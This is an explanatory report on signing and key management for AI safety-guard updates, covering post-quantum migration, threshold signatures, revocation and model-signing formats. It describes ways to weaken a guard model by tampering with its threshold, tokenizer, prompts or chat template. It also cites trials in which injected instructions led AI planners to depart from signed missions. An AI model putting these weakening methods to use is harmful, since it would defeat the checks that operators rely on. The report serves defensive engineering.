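The discovery became public when the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had reported it to them. A day later, in December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed it. According to Martin, he would not tell reporters whether the threat involved quantum computers, but said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

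In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) then said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. NIST's quantum-resistant standards use different mathematics and are not affected, and the discovery is unrelated to the lattice papers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

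Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly named the affected algorithms. Outsiders have tried to identify them from the advisory in which the NSA tells operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the advisory's examples, which include DSA, EdDSA, and ECDSA on curves other than P-384 and P-521, two large curves that NIST recommends.

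The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads this as a warning about 256-bit curves. He concludes that they are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The advisory would probably have contained the same list without any new attack. Garrett adds that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each type, so an omitted algorithm is not necessarily insecure.

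Hurst's objection is good, and the list by itself proves little. Still, the rumour that Cook relayed and the algorithm from Bochum also concern elliptic curves, so a careful company should not create new long-lived keys on 256-bit curves, including Ed25519. It cannot assume that RSA is safe either.

The secrecy may not protect anyone for long. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, and they point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If the flaw lets an attacker compute a private key from a public one, they can get everything they need from any captured server.

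### The timetable for changing

US rules now set dates for the change, and several companies have chosen earlier ones for themselves:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems |
| 2029 | Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare plan to finish moving theirs |
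| End of 2030 | UK target for the highest-priority systems |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve schemes |
| 31 December 2031 | Priority US federal systems must use quantum-resistant signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic-curve schemes |

Otto (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the purchasing rule comes from CNSA 2.0, the NSA's current list of approved algorithms. The list allows only ML-DSA-87 for general-purpose signatures. It also allows LMS and XMSS for software and firmware, but not SLH-DSA, so a supplier to these systems would have to adapt the advice at the start of this section.

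President Trump set the 2031 deadline in Executive Order 14412, published in June 2026. The deadline covers "high value assets" and "high impact systems", according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). Coker also reports Microsoft's 2029 date for its full migration, which would include the signatures on Windows software.

NIST's dates come from the final version of its transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), written partly to support the order. "Deprecated" means that an organisation may still use an algorithm but has to weigh the risk, and "disallowed" means that it may not. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weakest approved keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030. The final report deprecates every approved key size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*), so moving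 from RSA-2048 to RSA-3072 no longer gives a company more time under the rules.

Many organisations may miss these dates. NIST estimates that a full transition takes 10 to 20 years. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) cites an October audit in which none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out three preparatory steps.

The chat company is probably free to choose its own date, and it controls both the signing machines and the servers, but it may still have to wait for suppliers. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists security hardware, certificates and software libraries among the things that must support the new algorithms first. The company should ask now when its HSM will be able to sign with ML-DSA.

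### Requiring two signatures from different algorithms

The company could hedge by using a hybrid signature, signing each update with both ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA on P-384. The servers would install the update only if both signatures were valid, so an attacker would have to break both algorithms. If each had an independent 5% chance of being broken within ten years, the chance of both being broken would be 0.25%.

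The servers must require both signatures. If they accepted either one, the attacker could choose the weaker algorithm, and the chance of at least one failing would be 9.75%. The rule also has to be stored on the server. If the number of required signatures were set in the update, an attacker who had broken ECDSA could remove the ML-DSA signature and change the number to one.

A hybrid signature is most useful against mistakes in new software. Developers have had decades to find errors in ECDSA and RSA programs, but much less time with ML-DSA. NIST permits hybrid signatures if at least one of the algorithms is approved. Moody and colleagues warn that the added complexity can create security risks, and that organisations will usually have to make a second change later to remove the older algorithm.

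Requiring both checks can also block updates that are needed. If either check has a bug, the servers reject every update, including an urgent repair to a guard model that has started missing attacks. Since quantum computers would break ECDSA, a hybrid of this kind protects against them only as well as ML-DSA alone.

For the next few years, I think the extra protection is worth the trouble for a company that signs a few files a week and can test both checks before each release. It makes less sense for a root key in read-only memory, where adding ECDSA to SLH-DSA would protect only against programming errors in SLH-DSA, and the device could never remove the ECDSA check.

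### Changing algorithms without letting an attacker change them back

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm without redesigning or interrupting the system that uses it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats it as part of the move to quantum-resistant algorithms, because cryptography is now changing faster than organisations are used to. Hurst likewise wants companies to be able to change algorithms again without an outage.

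But a system that can change its algorithm may also let an attacker choose a worse one. In 2015 the security researcher Tim McLean described this flaw in several software libraries for JSON Web Tokens, small signed files that websites use to record who has logged in. Each token listed the algorithm for checking it, and some libraries accepted tokens that listed the algorithm as "none" and had no signature.

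McLean also found a subtler attack on websites that used RSA signatures and gave the library their RSA public key to check them. An attacker could make a token that named a message authentication code instead of RSA, and compute the tag using the public key as the shared secret. The library then used the algorithm named in the token, checked the tag with the same public key, and accepted it, so the attacker didn't have to break RSA or the authentication code.

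The chat company can prevent both attacks by storing the name of one algorithm next to each public key on its servers. The server then uses that algorithm whatever the update says. To move from ECDSA to ML-DSA, the company would go through these steps:

1. Send out new checking code that supports both algorithms, signed with the old ECDSA key.
2. Send the new ML-DSA public key, also signed with the old key. Each server stores it with the label "ML-DSA-87 only".
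3. Sign every update with both keys until all 1,000 servers confirm that they have the new code and key.
4. Tell the servers to require the ML-DSA signature from then on.
5. When the hybrid period ends, send an instruction signed with both keys that permanently removes the old one.

Until step 4, an attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can send the servers their own public key and take over the process. The company therefore has to finish step 4 before anyone can break ECDSA. If it starts afterwards, its staff will have to install the new key on each server by hand, or rely on a quantum-resistant root key that they installed when they built the server.

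Keeping the old key as a fallback would undo much of the benefit of switching, since an attacker would only need to make the servers fall back to it. The servers must also refuse to reinstall the checking code from before step 1, which has a valid signature but supports only ECDSA.

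## Holding, sharing and replacing the signing keys

Anyone who can use the signing key can change the guard on all 1,000 servers. The company therefore has to protect the key from the moment a machine generates it until the last server stops accepting it.

### Generating a key in front of witnesses

Nobody can tell from a public key how many people have copies of the private one, so the company needs evidence of how the key was generated. In a key ceremony, several people watch a machine generate a key while an operator follows a written script. The best-known ceremonies protect the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. IANA, which manages the top level of that directory, holds them for the root key that DNS software trusts. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) reports on these ceremonies, including one in El Segundo, California.

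The chat company could run a smaller version:

1. Two witnesses check the serial number and seals of a new hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs with a key it never releases. The operator connects it to a laptop with no network connection.
2. The HSM generates a key pair and outputs the public key.
3. Each witness writes down the hash of the public key.
4. The HSM signs a test file, and a second computer running different software verifies the signature.
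5. The HSM passes an encrypted copy of the private key to a second HSM, as a backup.
6. The witnesses sign the record, and the company locks the two HSMs in safes in different cities.

The witnesses can't see inside the HSM, so they wouldn't notice a faulty random number generator. But they can confirm that the key didn't come from a supplier or an engineer's laptop. The hash from step 3 also lets anyone check later that a server has the right root key.

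### PKfail

Many computer makers skipped this work. Most PCs have a feature called Secure Boot, which checks the signature on start-up software before running it. Four items in the PC's firmware control what it accepts:

- The platform key is the root. Its holder, normally the PC's manufacturer, authorises changes to the key exchange keys.
- The key exchange keys authorise changes to two lists. Microsoft holds one of these keys.
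- The allowed list contains the certificates and hashes of software that may run.
- The forbidden list contains those of software that must not run.

According to *PKfail* (2024), a report by the firmware security company Binarly, almost 850 device models had a platform key that their manufacturers had not made. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to PC makers, put test keys in its sample code and expected customers to replace them. Acer, Dell, Lenovo and others sold devices with the test keys still in place, although the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST".

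At least one of the private keys became public. Somebody who apparently worked for a firmware contractor posted it on GitHub in a file encrypted with a four-character password. Ordinary keyboard characters can make only about 81 million such passwords, so a computer can try them all. The file stayed online for at least four months.

An attacker with that private key and administrator rights on an affected PC does not need to exploit a software bug. They add their own key exchange key, use it to put a malicious program on the allowed list, and restart the machine. Secure Boot then lets the program run before Windows or Linux loads.

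The problem had been public since 2016. Binarly found that the number of affected firmware versions fell between 2017 and 2020, then rose again. The manufacturers should have generated their own keys in HSMs, but CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) notes that no automatic check stopped them from shipping a test key. AMI told the center that it supplies test keys only for development.

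In 2019 a Linux firmware service began searching for the words "DO NOT TRUST", but it missed keys in compressed files. Comparing the key on each finished device with the hash from a ceremony would have caught every case, whatever the certificate was called.

### Offline root keys and online working keys

The HSM with the root key can stay switched off in a safe, because the company needs it only to certify the safety team's everyday working key. The working key has to be in an HSM connected to the release system, where it is easier to attack. If each certificate lasts 90 days, somebody has to open the safe about four times a year.

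A key that never leaves its HSM can be lost if the HSM breaks down. Richard Hughes, who runs the Linux firmware service, reported that at least one manufacturer had lost access to its private platform key (Edge, 2025, *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration*). A key may also have to be abandoned while its HSM still works. IANA generated a new DNS root key in 2023 and abandoned it because the HSM had reached the end of its life, according to a timeline from nog.fi. Before buying an HSM, the company should find out how it would move a key to the next model.

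### Stealing a key and borrowing the HSM

A thief who copies a private key can sign any file, at any time, on their own computer without leaving a record in the company's logs. An attacker who breaks into the release system but can't extract the key has to send each request to the HSM, which can log it. This attacker can no longer sign once the company cuts the connection.

Signatures an attacker has already obtained remain valid after the company cuts off their access. In ten minutes, an attacker could get a threshold of 1.7 signed with each of the next 500 version numbers, and use those signatures months later. So the company also has to find out what the attacker signed.

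The company can detect unauthorized signatures by comparing the number of signatures in the HSM's log with the number of files it has released. If the log shows 212 signatures and the company has released 211 files, somebody signed something else. The HSM usually receives only a hash, so the company cannot learn from the log what the extra file contained, but it can set every server to reject that hash. The log must be on a machine that the release system cannot edit, or the attacker will remove the evidence.

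The HSM can also limit the damage by signing only a few files per day or waiting for a person to press a button. An AI agent that prepares updates should be able to submit them for review but have no way to send requests to the HSM.

### How many signatures to require

With a k-of-n rule, an attacker needs k keys, while the company can still sign with up to n − k keys unavailable. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining each key in a given year, and each key has a 5% chance of being unavailable when an urgent update is ready, because its holder is ill or has lost it. Assume for now that what happens to one key doesn't affect the others.

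Under a 3-of-5 rule, there are ten ways to pick three keys from five. The chance that an attacker has exactly three is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², and adding the small chances of four or five gives about 0.001%. The company cannot sign an update if at least three keys are unavailable. If each key has a 5% chance of being unavailable, the same calculation gives 0.12%.

| Signatures required | Chance an attacker can sign | Chance the company cannot sign |
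|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% (a probability of 10^-10) | 23% |

The 3-of-5 rule is better than a single key in both columns. Requiring all five signatures makes theft even less likely, but delays almost one urgent update in four.

These figures are too optimistic because the keys are not independent. If all five holders use the same model of HSM, one flaw in it may expose every key. If they work in one office, a fire or a burglar can reach all the keys. If they approve updates after reading the same summary from one reviewer or AI model, an attacker who deceives that reviewer or model gets all the signatures without stealing a key.

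Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an event like this gives an attacker all five signatures. The attacker's chance of success rises from 0.001% to 0.101% under the 3-of-5 rule, about a hundred times higher, and to 0.1% under the 5-of-5 rule. Requiring two extra signatures then makes almost no difference to security, but still leaves the company unable to sign 23% of the time. Buying a second brand of HSM or having two people read the actual files would do more good than raising k.

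Several key holders can also be absent for the same reason. According to nog.fi, IANA had planned to prepare a new DNS root key in 2020, but the pandemic stopped key holders from travelling. In-person ceremonies did not resume until 2022.

### Separate signatures or one joint signature

The simplest way to apply a k-of-n rule is for each holder to have a key pair and for the server to count valid signatures, as in the flexHEG design. Alternatively, the holders can use a threshold signature, in which each holds a share of one private key and they jointly produce one signature.

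With the toy private key x = 7 and q = 11, the company can set up a 2-of-3 rule by picking a random number, say 3, and giving holder number i the share 7 + 3i mod 11. The three shares are 10, 2 and 5. They lie on a straight line, modulo 11, that equals x at i = 0, so any two shares determine x, while one share alone leaves every value of x possible. Holders 1 and 2, for example, could compute 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves remainder 7 when divided by 11.

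But if they did that, whoever did the sum would have the private key. Schnorr's equation, s = k + xe, lets them sign without combining their shares:

1. Holder 1 picks the nonce 3 and holder 2 picks the nonce 1. They exchange g³ and g¹ and multiply them to get g⁴, so the joint nonce k is 4.
2. They hash g⁴ together with the update. Suppose the result, e, is 5.
3. Holder 1 computes 3 + (2 × 10) × 5 = 103, which leaves remainder 4.
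4. Holder 2 computes 1 − 2 × 5 = −9, which leaves remainder 2.
5. They add the results to get s = 6.

A signer with the whole key would get the same answer, since 4 + 7 × 5 = 39 also leaves remainder 6. Practical versions need extra steps to stop a dishonest holder from choosing a nonce after seeing the other holder's. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so nobody has the full key even at the start.

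| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Each server stores | n public keys and the number k | One public key |
| Each update carries | k signatures | One signature |
| An auditor can see who signed | Yes | Usually not |
| To replace a holder | Change the list on every server | Give the holders new shares |
| Holders can use different algorithms | Yes | No |

Threshold signatures suit devices whose checking code handles only one key. They also make it easy to replace a holder, but the private key stays the same, so any k former holders who kept their old shares can still sign.

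The chat company should use separate signatures rather than share one key among several signers. An ML-DSA key is hard to share because the signers must discard some results without revealing them to one another, and hash-based schemes have no equation that would let signers add their parts into one signature. Separate signatures also need little space here, since three ML-DSA-87 signatures take up less than 14 kilobytes and five SLH-DSA root keys fit into 320 bytes of read-only memory.

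### Who should hold the keys

Factories already divide control of software updates between suppliers and operators. OPC UA is a standard that lets industrial machines from different manufacturers exchange data. Under its rules for software updates, described in OPC Foundation's *Package signature*, the manufacturer signs a package to prove where it came from. A machine builder or plant operator can then add a signature that approves the package for a particular plant. The operator can configure its machines to reject any package without that approval, even if the manufacturer's signature is valid.

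The standard fits AI safety software well because each party vouches for something it knows. A new guard model can be installed only after its supplier confirms which file it built and the chat company confirms that it tested that file with its own users' requests and wants it on its servers.

Two signatures may still not be enough if both parties want a weaker guard. A supplier wants satisfied customers, and the company may earn more when the guard blocks less. An outside evaluator has less reason to approve a weak guard, although it may depend on the company for its fees and may be slow to respond at night. A regulator has public authority but would need staff who can test guard models. If every update required the regulator's signature, the government could also veto changes to what the chatbot may discuss.

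A sensible compromise is to ask for more signatures when a change could weaken the guard:

- Two members of the safety team can lower the threshold or add a forbidden subject.
- Raising the threshold or removing a subject also requires the evaluator's signature.
- A new guard model requires the supplier, the safety team and the evaluator, because a server cannot work out whether it is stricter than the old one.
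- The regulator can hold one of five root keys, with three needed to sign. It then has a say in who controls updates, but no veto over them.

The first rule needs a lower limit on the threshold. Otherwise two people could set it to 0 and block every request.

Each organisation also needs more than one key. If the supplier, company and evaluator had one key each, at least one key would be unavailable 14% of the time. If each organisation instead held three keys and needed any two to sign, at least one organisation would be unable to sign 2.2% of the time. An attacker would have to defeat all three organisations, and the probability of that is about 3 × 10^-11 if they are independent.

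### Telling the servers to reject a key

To revoke a stolen key, the company sends every server a signed instruction to stop accepting it. A server that is switched off for repairs misses the instruction, and an attacker who controls the network can hold the instruction back without the server being able to detect it. Restoring a server from last month's backup also restores the old list of trusted keys, so the server will again accept updates signed with the stolen key.

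Secure Boot's forbidden list works this way. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, a page from the developers of the Linux update tool fwupd, reports over 10 million updates to the list with a success rate above 99%. That is very good for software that has to work on so many kinds of hardware, but a 1% failure rate would still leave 100,000 devices without the latest revocations.

An expiry date works without a message, but only if the device has the correct date. Firmware developers commenting on Edge's article explain that Secure Boot generally ignores the dates in certificates. Clocks drift, and an attacker with administrator rights can turn them back. Enforcing the dates could also stop a PC's graphics or network card from starting. When a Secure Boot certificate expires, Microsoft stops signing with the old key, but most PCs will probably go on accepting its signatures, so anyone who stole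 the private key could keep using it.

The chat company has an advantage over a PC maker because it can reach all its machines. When a server returns from repair or is restored from a backup, the company should make it fetch the current key list before it handles any requests.

### How an old root key introduces a new one

Operators usually replace a root key by having the old key sign the new one. The DNS root key changed this way in October 2026, for only the second time. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the key's intended life as five years, but eight years had passed since the first change.

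IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) give the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes it, signed with the old key |
| 10 February 2025 | DNS software that updates its keys automatically begins to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaces the old one for signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke the old key |

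The software waits 30 days so that, if a thief has the old key and publishes a key of their own, the old key's real owner has time to notice and react. The long overlap afterwards gives slower systems time to catch up. In July, ICANN, which oversees IANA's work, said that more than 95% of the systems that report which keys they trust had adopted the new key. It announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected.

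This method fails if the thief also controls a server's network connection, because they can show the server their own key for 30 days and hide the owner's warning. The company should therefore generate a spare root key at the first ceremony, install both public keys on every server and keep the spare's private key in a different city. If someone steals the main root key, the company can use the spare to revoke it. With a 3-of-5 rule for the root, if one holder's key is stolen, the other four holders can revoke it.

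The owner can't replace a permanently fixed key. Intel's Boot Guard, for example, checks a PC's firmware against a hash fused into the hardware (Binarly, 2025). The manufacturer can't easily change the hash, so a stolen key may remain useful to an attacker until the owner throws the computer away.

### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft had to replace keys on most of the world's PCs, many of them made by companies that had stopped supporting them. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists the old certificates, all from 2011:

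| Certificate | What its key signs | Expiry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | 24 June |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | Other companies' start-up software | 27 June |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows boot loader | 19 October |

Microsoft could use its old key exchange key to add new certificates to the allowed list, but it could not replace the key exchange key itself without a signature from the manufacturer's platform key. A manufacturer that had lost its platform key could not provide that signature. On a PC whose platform key is a PKfail test key, the change has to be signed with the test key, unless somebody replaces that key first.

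The order of the steps also mattered. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* warns that a PC may fail to start if its boot manager has a 2023 signature but its firmware trusts only the 2011 certificate. Windows therefore adds the new certificate to the allowed list before installing the newly signed boot manager, as Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* explains.

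Nobody had ever updated a key exchange key on this scale. In July 2025, Hughes reported that about 98% of these updates and 99% of updates to the allowed list were succeeding through the Linux service. Some failed because the firmware had run out of storage space. Microsoft did not extend the automatic update to most supported consumer PCs until June 2026, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026). A month later, it had paused the update on some devices with faulty firmware while HP issued a repair, according to TechRadar's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026).

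Some older PCs may never get the new certificates. Digital Citizen reports that Dell does not plan to release the necessary firmware for models whose support ended before 2026, and that HP excludes some PCs from 2018 or earlier.

The last certificate expired in October without a mass failure. PCs that missed the change still start and install ordinary Windows updates, but Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says they can no longer receive additions to the forbidden list or fixes to the start-up software. They will keep trusting any program on the allowed list, even if researchers later find that attackers can exploit it.

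This was a reasonable choice for home computers, since locking millions of people out would have done more harm, but it would be a poor one for the chat company's guard. At a 98% success rate, 20 of the company's 1,000 servers would miss a new root key, and it can take those out of service and install the key by hand.

Microsoft will also have to repeat the process. It plans to move Windows to quantum-resistant signing in 2027, according to *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026), and a separate set of Windows Update certificates expires in May and June of that year.

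### A drill for a missing key

One missing key makes a 3-of-5 rule much weaker. If a thief has it, they need only two of the other four keys, and their chance of being able to sign rises from 0.001% to about 0.06%. The company now needs signatures from three of the four remaining holders, so the chance that it cannot sign rises from 0.12% to 1.4%. A holder who can't find their key rarely knows whether someone took it, so the company should treat every lost key as stolen.

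Twice a year, the safety team can practise on a group of test servers with five keys that it uses for nothing else:

1. The organiser tells the engineer on duty that one key is missing, and secretly asks one of the other holders not to answer their phone.
2. The engineer disconnects the HSMs from the release system, copies their logs and compares the signatures with the list of releases.
3. The engineer calls the remaining holders on numbers recorded in advance. An attacker could otherwise fake the emergency to get signatures.
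4. Three holders read and sign an instruction that revokes the missing key and adds a replacement, which the company has generated in front of witnesses.
5. The engineer sends out the instruction and lists every server that hasn't confirmed it within an hour. The company takes those servers out of service.
6. A tester signs a harmless file with the missing key and two valid ones, then sends it to every server, including one restored from last month's backup. All of them should reject it.
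7. The organiser records how long each step took and who could not do their part.

Every second year, the organiser should instead announce that the root key is missing. Somebody then has to travel to the other city, open the safe and check whether the spare still works.

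## Packaging and signing an AI safety update

Once the chat company has set up its keys, it has to decide exactly what the key holders will sign. Its guard consists of several files, and an attacker only needs to change one that nobody signed.

### The files that change the guard's behaviour

Suppose the safety team signs its 16-gigabyte guard model and its rule file, but not the threshold file. An insider can then switch off the guard by changing the threshold from 0.7 to 1.7, and both signatures will still pass verification on every server.

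The threshold is one of at least six parts that can weaken the guard:

| Part | What someone could do by changing it |
|---|---|
| Guard-model weights | Make the guard give low scores to requests on one subject |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces a model reads | Make the guard read a dangerous word as a harmless one |
| Threshold file | Set a score that no request can reach |
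| Rule file | Remove a forbidden subject |
| System prompts | Tell the chat model or the guard to allow more |
| Enforcement code | Ignore the guard's score, or treat a crash as a score of 0 |

Small supporting files matter too. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites attacks that leave a model's weights unchanged and hide a backdoor in its chat template, which formats conversations for the model.

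The team should also look for settings outside the files. If the enforcement code accepts a threshold from the command that starts it, an attacker can set it to 1.7 there without changing the signed file. The code should take the threshold only from the signed file.

Signing each file separately would not stop an attacker from combining files from different versions. Suppose the old guard model gives dangerous requests a score of about 0.9 and has a blocking threshold of 0.7, while the new model gives them about 0.5 and has a threshold of 0.4. An attacker could install the new model with the old threshold. Both files would have valid signatures, but most dangerous requests would score below the threshold and get through. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends a single signature over a manifest, which lists all the files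 with their hashes.

### Building the manifest

The safety team could package an update like this:

1. Put every file that affects the guard in one folder.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file.
3. List the path and hash of each file, in alphabetical order of path.
4. Add the update's version number and expiry date, which let servers refuse old updates.
5. Add the target system, here "production chat servers", and the purpose, "install as guard".
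6. Write all this down in one fixed encoding.
7. Have the required key holders sign the result, and send the manifest and signatures out with the files.

A server first verifies the signatures on the manifest, then hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If an insider has changed the threshold to 1.7, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches. The insider could put the new hash in the manifest, but the manifest's signatures would then fail verification.

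The server must also reject files that are not on the list. Many programs let an optional local settings file override the main one, so an attacker might change the software's behavior by adding such a file, without changing any of the signed ones.

Options that skip files need the same care. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to skip two items in the check that belong to the version-control program Git. Skipping these is harmless, but if someone could add the threshold file to the skipped items, the original problem would return.

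### Why the encoding has to be fixed

A signature covers a string of bytes, but different bytes can represent the same information. A threshold of 0.7 could also appear as 0.70, and the manifest's fields could come in a different order. If a server rebuilds the manifest from its own records and writes one number differently, it gets a different hash and rejects a genuine update. A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one way to write each manifest.

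It is more dangerous if two different updates produce the same bytes. Suppose the company wrote small settings one after another, with nothing between them, and signed the result. Version 11 with a threshold of 0.7 would become "110.7", which a server could also read as version 1 with a threshold of 10.7. The signature would be valid for both. Writing the length before each value removes the ambiguity, so "2:11 3:0.7" can be read only one way.

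Repeated names cause a similar problem. In JSON, a common format for settings, a file can contain "threshold" twice, first with the value 0.7 and then with 1.7. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. A key holder could therefore see 0.7 on the screen and sign a file that the servers read as 1.7. The company's canonical encoding should forbid repeated names, and the servers should reject any manifest that contains them.

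### Why the manifest states a purpose

Suppose the safety team also signs a list of guard models that failed its tests, so that auditors can see what it rejected. Like a manifest, the list contains file names and hashes. If nothing in the signed bytes distinguishes the two, an attacker can send the servers the signed list along with one of the failed models, and the servers will install that model.

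Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, use a purpose label to prevent this kind of reuse in a system for robots. Before a robot starts work, its operator signs

hash(label ‖ encoded mission),

where ‖ means "followed by" and the label is a fixed text that the system uses only for missions. A signature on any other kind of record covers different bytes, so it fails when the robot checks it as a mission. The encoding also includes a format version, so nobody can quietly change what a field means.

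The target field limits where an update is valid. If a signed manifest for the research group's threshold of 0.95 had named the test machines as its target, the production servers could have rejected the copied file.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested a similar limit on what a robot may do. In 240 trials, an attacker's instructions led two AI planners to depart from the signed mission 109 times. The check against the mission rejected all 109 resulting actions. The test was small and preliminary, and the result depended on the operator having signed a suitably narrow mission.

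### OpenSSF Model Signing

The company can use an existing file format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of freely shared software, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025 and published the format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, whatever their format or size.

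An OMS signature is a separate file with three layers:

- The innermost layer is the manifest, with the name and hash of each file.
- The next layer, an envelope called DSSE, adds the signature. It covers the exact bytes of the manifest and a label for their type, so a server can verify the bytes it received before trying to interpret them.
- The outer layer holds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

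OMS was designed for publishing models, so it does not cover everything in the company's manifest. When it came out, the tools did not yet support its section for extra fields. The company can instead put the version, expiry date, target and purpose in a small file in the same folder. The OMS signature then covers that file too, but the company has to write the code for its servers to read the file and enforce what it specifies.

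OMS works with several kinds of key, including ordinary key pairs and certificates from a company's own authority. The tool can also use PKCS#11, the usual way for programs to communicate with an HSM, so the safety team would not have to move its keys.

### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

OMS also supports Sigstore, a free signing service that replaces long-lived keys with short-lived ones. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models:

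1. The developer, or the automated program that trained the model, proves its identity through a login service.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. It lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The signing program signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, which also helps a company notice signatures it did not expect.

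The log entry lets people verify the model after the certificate expires. They check that the signature came from a particular identity, so they don't need to know the signer's public key in advance. IBM, for example, tells users to check that the account "Granite.Preview@ibm.com" signed its models, though it still calls the feature experimental.

Someone who steals one of these private keys can do little with it once the certificate expires. But anyone who takes over the login account can get a new certificate and sign whatever they like. Users also have to trust the login service and Sigstore's certificate authority.

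The chat company would do better to use Sigstore to check a supplier's models than to approve its own updates. The safety team already has keys in HSMs, and a stolen password should not be enough to change the guard. Sigstore has usually used ECDSA, so the company would also need to find out whether Sigstore can use ML-DSA instead.

### Who signs their models

NVIDIA's NGC was the first large model catalogue to adopt OMS. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. A user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the OpenSSF tool to check the signature. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting OMS too.

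NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. The chat company should therefore obtain the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through another channel and store it on its own servers.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points. The developer would then add the second signature only if the model still matched the first.

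### How long it takes to hash a large model

A server can hash a threshold file almost instantly, but a guard model takes longer because the server has to read every byte of it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needed up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than many current models.

Hashing a file the ordinary way is slow because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry, presented in October 2025, divides the model's weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and uses a graphics processor (GPU) to hash many blocks at once. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, much as LMS does with its one-time keys.

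Sentry's fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The 269-fold gain was for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, which most processors have special instructions to speed up, the gain was at most about 30 times on the main test GPU and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs.

The tree of hashes gives a different result from ordinary SHA-256, so the signer has to use the same tree method and record it in the manifest. Sentry can also sign on the GPU, but this requires copying the private key into the GPU's memory. A company that keeps its keys in HSMs should use the GPU only for hashing and send the hash to the HSM for signing.

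Spoczynski and Melara (October 2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system from Intel Labs that could run on several makers' GPUs. They estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. About three of those seconds would be spent copying the model to the GPU, at the 32 gigabytes per second they give for a fast connection.

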